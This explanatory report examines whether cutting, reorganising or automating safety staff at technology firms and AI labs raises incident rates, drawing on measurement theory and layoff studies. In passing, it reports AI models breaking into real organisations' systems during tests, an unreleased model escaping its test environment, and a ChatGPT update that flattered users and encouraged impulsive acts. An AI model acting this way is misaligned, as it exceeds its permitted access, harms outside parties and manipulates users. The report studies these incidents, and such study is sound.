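# How cutting safety staff changes incident rates at technology firms

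## What counts as safety staff, a staff cut and an incident

Safety staff are people whose main job is to prevent, detect or respond to harm from a firm's products or operations. On a social media platform, most of them work in trust and safety, which writes and enforces the rules on content and conduct. At a company that builds AI models, some work on an alignment team, which studies how to make models act as intended, and others on a preparedness team, which tests models for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Since 2022, Twitter (now X), Meta, TikTok and OpenAI have all cut, reorganised or automated parts of this work. Critics expect more harm to follow, but Meta and OpenAI dispute their account. Which side is right depends on facts that outsiders can rarely observe, and partly on what each side means by "safety staff", "cut" and "incident".

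*Key Functions and Roles*, a guide from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), counts as trust and safety staff the moderators who review posts, policy writers, engineers who build automatic enforcement, data scientists who estimate how much rule-breaking a platform contains, and investigators who trace networks of abuse. Two firms that each cut a hundred trust and safety jobs can therefore lose different abilities. A firm that cuts a hundred of its several thousand reviewers will have a longer queue of posts to review, while a firm that cuts a hundred investigators and data scientists might lose everyone who knew what abuse its platform contained.

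### Four jobs that safety staff do

Twitter's launch of paid verification in November 2022 illustrates the platform side of safety work, mostly through its failures. Twitter had long given a blue check mark to prominent accounts it had vetted. On 9 November, Elon Musk, the company's new owner, began selling the mark for $8 a month, and people promptly bought it to impersonate officials, celebrities and companies. Twitter stopped new sign-ups the next day.

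Some safety work prevents harm before it starts. Platformer's *Elon only trusts Elon*, a newsletter report that drew on internal documents, describes one small success of this kind, in which trust and safety staff won support for a separate "official" badge for some high-profile accounts. An AI lab can do the equivalent by holding back a model. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, the company tests a model before release and, if the remaining risk is too high, does not deploy it until further safeguards reduce that risk.

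Detection means finding harm that is under way or already done. Twitter's staff struggled with it during the launch because the company had not built a quick way to tell newly bought check marks from old ones, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached an outside company's systems during testing, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed more than 141,000 past runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic announced them on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

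Someone then has to respond, and speed matters a lot. Twitter took six hours to remove a post in which a fake account for the drug company Eli Lilly announced free insulin. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the response to a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about another day. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a much larger response, in which OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

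Safety staff can also object to a launch. Before Twitter began selling check marks, its trust and safety team wrote a seven-page list of recommendations that put impersonation of world leaders and advertisers in the highest risk category. The product director in charge declined every suggestion that would have delayed the launch. At OpenAI, some expert testers said that the flattering model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed that against good test scores and happy trial users, launched the model, and later called the decision "the wrong call". Those testers were experienced model designers, so on a strict definition they were not safety staff, and a count of safety jobs would miss them. Both launches went ahead while the objectors were still in their jobs, which complicates any claim that a later incident happened because such people had gone.

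### Five things the press calls a cut

Layoffs are the clearest form of downsizing, a planned reduction in headcount that can also come through buyouts or unfilled posts. TikTok laid off trust and safety staff in July 2026, for the second year running, but did not tell The Straits Times how many had lost their jobs in Singapore (*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). Without that number, researchers cannot relate the size of the cut to the size of any change in harm.

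Voluntary departures can look like staff cuts from outside, though the firm can refill the post. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covers safety researchers who quit OpenAI and Anthropic within days of each other in February 2026. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, resigned just after the check mark launch, partly because Musk had ignored his team's warnings, according to the Benton Institute's *Twitter’s Former Trust and Safety Chief Says He Left*. Resignations like Roth's are hard to use as evidence. Safety had arguably got worse before he left, so his exit may be as much a result of the trouble as a cause of it.

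Firms sometimes reassign a safety team's members without cutting any jobs. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior people in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team but does not deny the new arrangement. Headcount may not have changed. The concern is that no single group now sees all the risks together, and the counter-argument is that risk analysts do better work alongside engineers. Google's transfer of its 90-person AI responsibility team from its DeepMind laboratory to global affairs raises a similar issue. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears for the team's access, independence and ability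 to spot threats.

Outsourcing shifts the work to another company, which the platform's own operations staff then manage. Meta has long used outsourced human moderators in Kenya to save money (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The number of people reviewing posts may stay the same or even grow. Counts that include only employees also miss cuts to outsourced workers. Twitter, for example, laid off about half its employees in early November 2022, then a week later dropped about 4,400 of its roughly 5,500 contractors, including content moderators.

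The fifth kind of cut is replacement by software. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026 and that the company planned to replace 90 percent of its review staff. Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage in which employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some of them smaller by half or two-thirds. Both accounts could be true, because reviewing capacity can rise even as headcount falls sharply and the people who understood the hard cases leave.

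Real staff cuts rarely fit a single category. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety left at the same time as the company merged safety into research in July 2026. In Ireland and Spain, TikTok and Meta combined three kinds of cut. They eliminated hundreds of moderators' jobs, turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*).

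### Incidents, exposure and severity

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (OECD, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A danger that has not yet caused harm is a hazard. In the Anthropic case, the test environment's unnoticed internet connection was a hazard. It became an incident when one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository and 15 real systems ran it.

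Severity is the amount of harm that one event does. The OECD's scale runs from incident through serious incident to disaster. OpenAI's framework covers the most severe events, including any single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A count that ignores severity can mislead, because a fake insulin post and a mass poisoning would each add one to it.

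An incident rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which such an event could have happened. In the standard formula for workplace statistics, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics multiplies the number of injuries and illnesses by 200,000 and divides by the hours employees worked. The 200,000 represents the hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. In the bureau's example, a company with 11 cases in 130,000 hours has a rate of 11 × 200,000 / 130,000, or 16.9 per 100 full-time workers. The same formula is used to calculate separate rates for more serious cases, such as injuries that keep someone off work.

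Platforms and labs need other denominators, perhaps posts viewed or model queries. The choice of denominator changes the rate. Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 test runs come to about two per 100,000, but a model could reach a real system only if its test had a live internet connection. If only some of the runs had one, the rate among those runs was higher.

A site with few workers can have no injuries one year and three the next by chance. OSHA (2016), the US workplace safety regulator, suggests that small sites combine three years of data to reduce these swings, and warns against judging safety by one indicator. Severe incidents at technology firms are also rare, so the same caution applies.

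### How records can fall while harm rises

Everything so far assumes that somebody can count the incidents. What a firm or a researcher actually has is recorded incidents, the ones that somebody noticed and reported:

recorded incidents = true incidents × share detected and reported

Detection is one of the jobs that safety staff do, so a cut can change both terms on the right at once. Take an invented platform whose exposure stays constant:

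| | True incidents | Share detected and reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| After the cut | 130 | 40% | 52 |

Recorded incidents fall by 13 percent, from 60 to 52, while true incidents rise by 30 percent, from 100 to 130. Management could publish the 52 in good faith as evidence that the cut did no damage. Detection doesn't have to fall to 40 percent for this to happen. With 130 true incidents, the firm still records 60 if it detects about 46 percent of them (60 / 130), and at any lower share the 30 percent rise looks like an improvement.

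Recorded incidents can also rise when actual incidents haven't. Anthropic's record of these break-ins went from none to three because staff looked for them, months after the earliest had happened. If Meta's software really does find 10 percent more violations, its recorded violations will rise by 10 percent even if what users post doesn't change. General layoffs can lower the share of incidents that get recorded even where every safety officer keeps their job, because workers who fear losing their jobs under-report injuries.

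How much a staff cut reduces detection depends on who was detecting incidents. OpenAI's framework lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press among the ways an incident may be discovered. Users and journalists continue to report problems after a layoff, though the firm may have fewer people to handle their reports. An event big enough to make the news will probably be recorded whatever the staffing, so counts of severe incidents are more trustworthy than counts of minor ones. However, counts of severe incidents also vary the most by chance.

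### Separating a cut from everything else that changed

Even if detection holds steady and the true incident rate rises after a cut, the cause may be a confounder, which is something else that changed at the same time and could explain the result. Twitter had many in late 2022. One was financial distress, as IBJ, an Indiana business newspaper, reported that Musk had told employees bankruptcy was possible. A firm that is short of money may lay off safety staff and also rush out a risky product, and the product may do the harm. Twitter's rules changed as well. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the Association for Progressive Communications, lists the return of suspended accounts and the sale of verification among the causes of the rise in abuse on the platform. Changes in who uses the platform can also affect the figures. The count of incidents may fall if a tenth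 of users leave, because people post less, and the rate may rise with no change in enforcement if the most peaceable users leave first.

Dates can sometimes rule out an explanation. Twitter's trust and safety team circulated its warning about impersonation on 1 November, before the layoffs, so it foresaw the problem from the product's design alone. The fake Eli Lilly post appeared before Twitter dropped its contractors, so their absence cannot explain the six-hour delay, though the earlier layoffs of employees might.

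Incidents can also affect staffing. Maxim, Parecki and Cornett write in *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, a guide based on their work at the video-call company Zoom, that trust and safety teams are "most often born in a crisis". If firms hire safety staff after incidents, a survey could find that the firms with the most incidents also have the most safety staff, and a careless reader might conclude that the staff caused the incidents.

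Difference-in-differences is a standard way to deal with some of this. It compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Suppose platform A cuts its safety staff and its incident rate rises from 50 to 80 per million posts viewed, while the rate at platform B, which cut nobody, rises from 40 to 55. A's rate rose by 30 and B's by 15. Assuming A's rate would also have risen by 15 without the cut, the estimated effect of the cut is the other 15. The platforms can start at different levels, but their rates need to have been on parallel paths, so researchers usually check whether they moved together in earlier periods.

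The subtraction removes only what A and B had in common, such as the effect of an election on both. The effect of a cash crisis at A alone stays in the estimate. The method also fails if B was cutting staff too, or if A's worst users moved to B. It does not correct for a fall in detection either. If it is applied to the figures in the table, with a second platform whose recorded incidents stay at 60, the cut appears to have prevented eight incidents when it actually added thirty. For these reasons, researchers prefer natural experiments, in which staffing changed for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and outcomes whose recording did not depend on the staff who were cut.

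A study also has to examine the same kind of cut as the one in dispute. Twitter's 2022 layoffs hit the whole company, including its safety functions, and Meta's 8,000 layoffs in May 2026 included people from its integrity teams, so figures from either firm mix the effects of general layoffs with those of cutting safety staff in particular. General layoffs remove workers of every kind and leave the remaining employees to take on the work that is left, whereas a cut to safety staff alone leaves fewer people to check what the rest of the firm continues to build and launch at full strength.

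## Why losing staff could raise risk, and why it might not

Most theories of how staff cuts lead to harm come from factories, ships and power stations. Several concern the survivors, the employees who remain after a downsizing. Other theories predict that shrinking or reorganising a safety team will do no harm and might even improve its work. The theories differ on when harm should appear and what kind it should be, so evidence can in principle distinguish between them.

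### The same work for fewer people

After a cut, reports of harmful posts keep arriving at the old rate, fewer people handle them, and each harmful post stays up for longer. The delay can grow much faster than the cut. Take an invented team that can handle 100 reports an hour and receives 80. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from a report's arrival to its resolution, in hours, is

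average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

For this team that is 1/20 of an hour, or 3 minutes.

| Staff cut | Capacity per hour | Average time to clear a report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 minutes |
| 10% | 90 | 6 minutes |
| 15% | 85 | 12 minutes |
| 19% | 81 | 60 minutes |
| 20% | 80 | Grows without limit |

After a 20 percent cut, the team can handle reports as fast as they arrive on average. The backlog still keeps growing, because reports arrive unevenly and the team can't use idle time in quiet hours to handle reports that haven't arrived yet.

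The formula treats the whole team as one fast reviewer who takes reports in order. It also assumes that reports arrive at random around a steady average and that handling times vary in a particular random way. In a real team, many people work side by side, so a report takes at least as long as one person needs to read it, but queues stay short until the team is closer to its limit. Daily peaks make delays worse. Managers can also put the worst reports first, or tell reviewers to spend less time on each report, which keeps the queue short but increases mistakes. Even so, a small cut does little harm to a team with plenty of slack but may do a lot to one near its limit, so the percentage cut alone is a poor guide to the damage.

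Overload may also put the workers themselves at risk. Lee, Tomas and colleagues (2023), in *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate*, propose that people under pressure to keep up output have less attention left for everything else, so they make slips of memory and concentration that get them hurt. The researchers surveyed 176 US workers twice, a month apart. Those under more pressure reported more slips, and those with more slips reported more injuries in the second survey. Pressure and slips were measured in the same survey, so the results don't establish which came first.

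If workload is the main cause, harm should rise soon after people leave and fall again once the firm adds capacity of any kind, even inexperienced contractors.

### Fear for one's job

Probst (2004) argues in *Safety and Insecurity* that employees who fear a layoff look for clues about what will keep them employed. If managers cut jobs but keep the old production targets, employees conclude that output matters most and start skipping safety steps. If the firm visibly values safety, and might consider it when choosing whom to lay off, the same fear should make employees more careful.

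Probst proposed this explanation to reconcile two earlier findings. Insecure workers had behaved less safely at food-processing plants where managers expected the same output from fewer people, but more safely at a glass manufacturer that was running safety campaigns and new training. Her own survey of 136 manufacturing workers fits the explanation.

A layoff might make the remaining staff more vigilant. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes organisations with unusually few accidents as "constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure", and the shock of a layoff might create a similar preoccupation. But an engineer who fears dismissal may hide a mistake that one who fears an accident would report.

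Fear can start when layoffs are announced, before anyone leaves or workloads rise, so a change in behaviour then would suggest fear, not workload, as the cause. It is harder to tell whether staff are being more careful or hiding incidents, because both lower the number of reported incidents. To tell the two apart, someone outside the team would have to watch whether people follow the safety rules.

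### What leaves with the people

Institutional knowledge is what an organisation can do because particular people know it, much of it unwritten. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, who studied wartime shipbuilding, proposed in 1990 that a firm's production experience wears away unless the firm keeps renewing it. The economist C. Lanier Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, applied their formula to Lockheed's L-1011 airliner:

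experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes built last month

Here δ is the share of experience that lasts from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the firm forgets nothing.

Lockheed built 250 of these planes between 1970 and 1984, at rates of 4 to 42 a year. As workers learned, the labour needed per plane fell, and the 112th took about a sixth as much as the first. Labour per plane then rose again, which learning alone cannot explain. Benkard's best estimate of δ was 0.96, which means about 61 percent of the firm's experience remained after a year (0.96¹²). He also estimated that doubling experience reduced labour by 35 to 40 percent. Together, these estimates imply that after a year without production, the next plane would take roughly 40 percent more hours.

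Benkard suggests that turnover and layoffs caused the forgetting, but he inferred it from production figures and did not measure turnover or layoffs. Lockheed may also have been an extreme case. Its union contract gave senior workers first claim on vacancies, so filling one job could move people in as many as ten others. Benkard measured hours of labour, so applying his result to safety also assumes that a team that has become slower has become worse at preventing harm.

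The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes conflicting evidence from the same industry. Costs rose slightly around strikes at the makers of the L-1011 and the MD-80, another airliner, then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had stayed and taken the strikers' places on the line, so the firms kept people who knew how to build the planes. But strikers usually come back, unlike many laid-off staff, so the strikes are better evidence that a few well-chosen people can preserve knowledge than that layoffs are harmless.

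Lost knowledge should do the most damage when something unfamiliar happens, such as a new type of fraud, and the least in routine work. New recruits would take a long time to rebuild that knowledge, whereas rehired former staff could restore it quickly. If the only problem were that the remaining staff had too much work, hiring either group would help about equally.

### Drift and dormant faults

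Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought that many accidents begin with people doing their ordinary jobs well. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as having three boundaries, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the workload is unbearable, or the work is unsafe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers save effort to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work towards the unsafe boundary. This can happen without anyone making a reckless decision, because people vary how they do a task from day to day and tend to settle on what is cheaper or easier.

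Safety campaigns counter this drift, but Rasmussen warns that they work only while they apply continuous pressure. Safety staff supply some of that pressure. If his theory is right, removing them should speed up the drift even if the written rules stay the same.

Backup defences make the drift hard to notice. Suppose three independent checks each miss one dangerous flaw in ten, so one flaw in 1,000 gets past all three. If one check lapses, ten times as many flaws get through, but the other two checks still catch 99 percent, so the system seems to work.

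A check can lapse when the person responsible for it leaves. The alert still fires and the procedure remains on paper, but no one reads the alert, and colleagues continue to rely on the check. Rasmussen found a related problem behind the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and the running of the ship had each economised within their own area, and none of them could see how their choices combined.

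The psychologist James Reason called such weaknesses "latent failures" in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). They are decisions or actions that lie dormant, sometimes for a long time, until a local event triggers an accident. Understaffing is one of his examples. He cites an analysis of 387 root causes of significant events at nuclear plants. Operators had initiated only about 8 percent, and most of the rest began with maintenance or with decisions by managers and organisations.

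If Reason is right, harm may lag a staff cut by years. Suppose a cut completely disables a defence against an event that happens at random, once every five years on average. The chance of having no accident is 82 percent over the first year and 37 percent over five years. A year without an accident is therefore weak evidence that a layoff was safe.

It also makes the theory hard to disprove, since its defenders can always say that the accident hasn't happened yet. Reason compared latent failures to dormant germs in the body, but he called the metaphor's terms "unacceptably vague" and thought the metaphor would fail if investigators could find such failures only after an accident. A fair test would count latent failures before any accident, such as overdue tests, unread alerts and controls with no named owner. If these don't increase after a staff cut, or if they increase but later accidents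 don't, drift and latent failure are poor explanations for that firm.

### Who is left to object

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, or leaving an organisation, from voice, or complaining in order to improve it. He notes that voice suffers badly when the most valuable members leave (Hirschman, reprinted 1994). If this theory holds for safety teams, slipping standards lead the people who care most to resign, managers then hear fewer objections, and standards slip further. Resignations should do more of this damage than random layoffs, because the people who care most are more likely to resign.

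Remaining staff might also keep quiet to protect their jobs, but the evidence for that is mixed at best. Rho, Riordan and colleagues surveyed workers in Illinois and Michigan in 2020 and found no significant link between job insecurity and speaking up (*Do workers speak up when feeling job insecure?*).

Losing staff who object to launches can only matter if the firm sometimes acted on their objections. Twitter launched paid verification despite its safety team's warnings, so the team's absence would have changed little about that decision. The useful figure is how many launches a firm delayed or altered after an internal objection, before and after the objectors left. If that number was already near zero before they left, a later rise in incidents needs another explanation.

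### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire in three ways. A single fault, such as a new guard who is working for the attackers, could defeat several defences at once (common-mode error). People could make less effort because they expect colleagues to do the job (shirking). People who feel better protected could also take bigger risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for the first two.

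Matthew Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), showed that the result depends heavily on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard. The table gives the chance of stopping an attack under each assumption, if the attackers win only when every guard fails.

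| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

On Sagan's numbers, cutting the force from five guards to two raises the chance of stopping an attack from 56 to 84 percent. With a multiplier of 0.85, the same cut slightly weakens security. With 0.95, the chance that an attack succeeds rises about ninefold, from just under 1 percent to about 8 percent. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because experienced organisations around the world use large guard forces, but he had no public data on how strong the effects are. He adds that guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away, so a cut could reduce the effort of those who remain. A force that can beat three attackers may also lose to ten. Similarly,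 a moderation team that copes with everyday spam may fail against an organised campaign.

Insiders are a hazard because staff who protect something usually have access to it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. That figure leaves out the thefts that guards prevented, so it can't show that fewer guards would mean fewer losses. Sagan warned against assuming that extra people always help, but he did not recommend cuts.

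A firm could test for shirking by planting known violations and measuring the share each reviewer catches before and after a staff cut. That share should rise if reviewers had been relying on one another, and fall if the cut leaves them overloaded.

### Safety staff inside product teams

A separate safety team can also encourage a kind of shirking if product engineers come to think of safety as somebody else's job. The alternative is to embed safety specialists in product teams. Rasmussen described a similar change in industry during the 1990s, as regulators moved from prescribing methods to setting goals. Companies then had to work out the details themselves, close to where the work was done, and safety became one of the criteria in ordinary decisions. He thought the change "makes the traditional, separate safety organisation obsolete". Embedded specialists can also see a design while it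 is still easy to change, when a separate team might not see it until the week before launch.

The best case against embedding comes from Rasmussen's own account of drift. Embedded specialists work under the same deadlines and cost pressure as their colleagues, and because they work on one product, they may not see how risks combine across several. When one manager is responsible for both production and safety, Reason explains, safety tends to lose out because spending on production brings quick, clear results, while spending on safety mostly brings an absence of accidents, which might have been luck. A separate team that reports to someone else has less to gain from a launch and can more easily oppose it.

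Whether a firm embeds safety staff in product teams or keeps them in a separate team may affect the kind of incident more than the number. Embedding should reduce flaws that a product's own designers could have fixed early. Separate teams should do better with launches where safety and the deadline conflict, and with harms that cross products, such as a scam that starts in an advertisement and continues in private messages. The most informative case would be a firm that switched from one arrangement to the other while keeping the same number of safety staff. Researchers would need to sort its incidents by type, because the total could stay level while one kind fell and the other rose.

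### Software in place of reviewers

Software could eliminate the review queue because a firm can add capacity in hours. Fatigue and fear of layoffs also don't affect its work. If it makes fewer mistakes than human reviewers, as Meta says its new systems do, cutting reviewers could reduce harm.

The main theoretical objection to replacing reviewers with software is Sagan's common-mode error. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, while a thousand reviewers make different ones. Suppose that human reviewers miss 10 percent of scam posts at random, and that software misses only 5 percent, but always the same type. A scammer who submits 20 posts to the human reviewers can expect them to catch 18. A scammer who learns which type the software misses can get all 20 past it. If many scammers learned this, the software could let through far more scams than the reviewers, despite having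 half their error rate when the firm tested it.

Automation can also make people worse at supervising it. Reason observed that elaborate automatic defences make a system hard for its operators to understand, and that those operators spend most of their time only monitoring it. If the firm has also laid off the reviewers who knew the difficult cases, the remaining staff may be slow to recognise a new pattern of failure.

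Having people check a random sample of the software's decisions every month would be a better test than an average accuracy score from before the launch, which cannot show whether mistakes cluster or become more common as abusers adapt. Bunn wanted independent teams to design the tests of guard forces because guards were unlikely to take their own shirking seriously. A firm that has replaced its reviewers has a similar reason not to look too hard for faults in the software.

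## Surveys and plant records after layoffs

Decades of research on layoff survivors has mostly found harm. Quinlan and Bohle (2009), in *Overstretched and unreciprocated commitment*, reviewed 20 years of international studies of downsizing, restructuring and job insecurity. Of the 86 studies that passed their quality checks, 73 (85 percent) had found worse health or safety among workers.

Publication bias, the tendency to publish striking results and shelve dull ones, could explain part of that figure but probably not all of it. If job cuts and insecurity made no difference, no more than about half of studies should find worse outcomes. Since 73 studies found them, there should be at least 73 that found no harm. The review has 13, so at least 60 more would have to be unpublished.

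The 85 percent figure doesn't measure how much harm there was. A study in which one extra worker per thousand slept badly would count the same as a study in which injuries doubled. The 86 studies also used "a range of measures", so we can't tell from the figure how many of them concerned accidents. Studies that measure more outcomes are also more likely to find an effect by chance. If layoffs had no effect, a study that tested ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold would still have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

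Frone and Blais (2020), in *Organizational Downsizing, Work Conditions, and Employee Outcomes*, analysed telephone interviews with 2,297 US workers from 2008 to 2011. Those whose employer had laid people off in the past year did worse on all 16 outcomes, which included fatigue, anger and wanting to quit, but not injuries. That is too consistent to be chance, but it doesn't establish that the layoffs caused the harm. Each person described the layoffs, the job and their own mood in a single call, and firms that lay people off may already have been unpleasant places to work.

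### Fear and injuries at two food plants

The psychologists Tahira Probst and Ty Brubaker studied injuries by surveying 237 workers in 1999 at two plants of a large US food-processing company (EHS Today, *Downsizing Can Lead to Increased Worker Illness, Injury*, 2001). At one plant the company had laid off an entire shift, and there were rumours that the whole plant would close. At the other it was replacing the swing shift with a night shift, so people who could not work nights, such as single parents without childcare, would lose their jobs. The plants processed poultry, and ABC News' *Downsizing Linked to Worker Injury* (2001) mentions sharp tools, boiling water and cold packing rooms, so a careless moment could easily hurt someone.

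Workers filled in questionnaires just after the announcements and again six months later. According to *Job insecurity can have an impact on worker safety* (2001), an article for occupational-health professionals, the questions covered job satisfaction, knowledge of safe behaviour and motivation to follow the safety rules. Workers also reported their own rule violations, accidents and injuries. Management expected both plants to keep production at its old level.

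Probst and Brubaker found that job insecurity was associated with knowing less about the safety rules and being less motivated to follow them. Less motivated workers complied less, and those who complied less had more accidents and injuries, especially to the wrists, hands and arms. Many employees told Probst that they took shortcuts to keep production up.

Both plants were cutting jobs, so the study compared more worried workers with less worried ones and had no plant without layoffs for comparison. It is also unclear whether the worry came before the accidents, because a worker who has just had an accident has good reason to fear dismissal. The answers were also self-reported, and an anxious person may remember more injuries and answer other questions more gloomily. This would link insecurity to injury even if anxiety had caused no accidents.

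In a laboratory experiment summarised in her 2004 paper, Probst tested whether the threat of layoffs leads to poor safety or the reverse. Participants she threatened with layoffs broke more safety rules and produced lower-quality work than those who felt secure. Because she created the threat herself, a poor safety record could not have caused it. But no participant risked losing their livelihood, so the experiment is better evidence that fear can change behaviour than of how much it does so in a real plant.

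In Probst's survey of manufacturing workers, job insecurity was associated with worse safety mainly among those who thought their company cared little about safety. The average effect of layoffs on safety across many firms could therefore be close to zero even if layoffs seriously harmed safety at some of them.

### Accidents that never reach the records

A study that uses company records avoids the problems of questionnaires but depends on workers reporting their accidents. Washington State University's *Work, stress and health* (2013) cites Probst's figure of three million reported work injuries and illnesses a year in the United States, and adds that some studies have found more than three-quarters of injuries go unreported. When the reported share is that low, a small change in it has a large effect on the recorded number. If workers go from reporting 25 percent of their injuries to 20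 percent, the recorded number falls by a fifth even if just as many people get hurt.

Fear of losing one's job appears to lower the share of accidents that workers report. In *The relationship between job insecurity and accident under-reporting*, Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta (2013) surveyed 786 employees of 24 US organisations and 563 employees of 20 Italian ones. They asked each person how many accidents they had had in a year and how many they had reported to the company. The two numbers were close among people who felt secure, and the gap widened as insecurity rose. Insecure workers were also more likely to have had an accident. In the detection formula for recorded incidents, fear therefore went with more true incidents and a lower reported share.

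The same pattern may appear in Probst's earlier survey of 136 workers. Workers who felt less secure in their jobs described more near misses (a correlation of 0.32) and were more likely to have been injured (0.20), but the link with accidents they had reported to a supervisor was weaker (0.15) and not statistically significant. With so few people, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance.

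Fear is only one reason workers don't report injuries. In seven studies reviewed in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, workers did not report an injury because it seemed minor or part of the job. In six, workers distrusted what would follow a report. Some preferred to collect the bonus their employer paid for a period without lost-time injuries.

Deaths are much harder to hide than minor accidents. Palali and van Ours (2017), in *Workplace accidents and workplace safety*, analysed fatal and non-fatal accidents in European Union countries and concluded that accident statistics can mislead because workers fear losing their jobs if they report an accident. If recorded minor accidents fall sharply in hard times while deaths hold steady, workers are probably reporting fewer of their accidents rather than having fewer. But few single firms have enough deaths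 for this comparison.

Estimates of under-reporting depend on what people remember, so someone who has forgotten a bruised hand will leave it out of a survey as well as the accident log. Probst, Petitta and Barbaranelli compared questions that relied on free recall with questions that relied on recognition in *Comparing recall vs. recognition measures of accident under-reporting. A two-country examination*. Surveys like these are good evidence that insecure workers report a smaller share of their accidents, but they are not a sound basis for correcting a particular company's figures.

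### Layoffs at an aluminium company

The most careful study of injuries after layoffs found no increase. *Layoffs and the mental health and safety of remaining workers* (Elser, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2019) used payroll, injury and medical-insurance records from 2003 to 2013 for 15,502 hourly workers at 30 US plants of one aluminium manufacturer. The researchers counted a layoff whenever a plant's hourly workforce shrank by 20 percent or more in a quarter, and found seven layoff events at eight plants, most of them in 2009, at the height of the recession.

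The researchers used difference-in-differences, following workers who kept their jobs from the same quarter a year earlier and using plants with no such layoff for comparison. Following the same people matters because if a plant had laid off its newest workers, and new workers get hurt more often, its injury rate could have fallen without anyone becoming safer.

The table shows the estimated change in the share of workers with each outcome in a quarter. The last column shows that change divided by the average for the whole workforce.

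| Outcome | Average share | Change after a layoff, in percentage points (95% interval) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded injury | 3.8% | −0.6 (−1.3 to 0.1) | −16% |
| Mental-health visit | 2.9% | +1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | +35% |
| Mental-health-related prescription | 14.5% | +1.4 (−0.06 to 2.7) | +10% |

Elser and colleagues had expected injuries to rise, but they found a fall. They call it small, which is true in percentage points, but it is fairly large as a proportion of all recorded injuries. In their discussion they describe the fall as statistically significant, yet the interval includes zero, running from a drop of about 35 percent to a rise of about 3 percent. The records are therefore compatible with no change in reported injuries but hard to reconcile with a big increase.

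The researchers suggest two explanations. Workers may have become more vigilant and been hurt less often, or they may have been hurt as often as before, or more often, but reported fewer of their injuries. Both would produce the same record, because the company's database contains only reported injuries. Reporting would have to fall considerably to hide a real increase. If true injuries had risen by 10 percent while recorded ones fell by 16 percent, the share that workers reported would have dropped by about a quarter.

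The researchers grouped opioids, which are strong painkillers, with antidepressants, sleeping pills and anxiety drugs, and opioids accounted for most of the increase in prescriptions. The share of workers with an opioid prescription rose by 1.6 percentage points, with an interval that excludes zero. Workers may have been treating injuries they had not reported. But Elser and colleagues point out that people may also have stocked up in case they lost their health insurance, or taken the drugs for distress.

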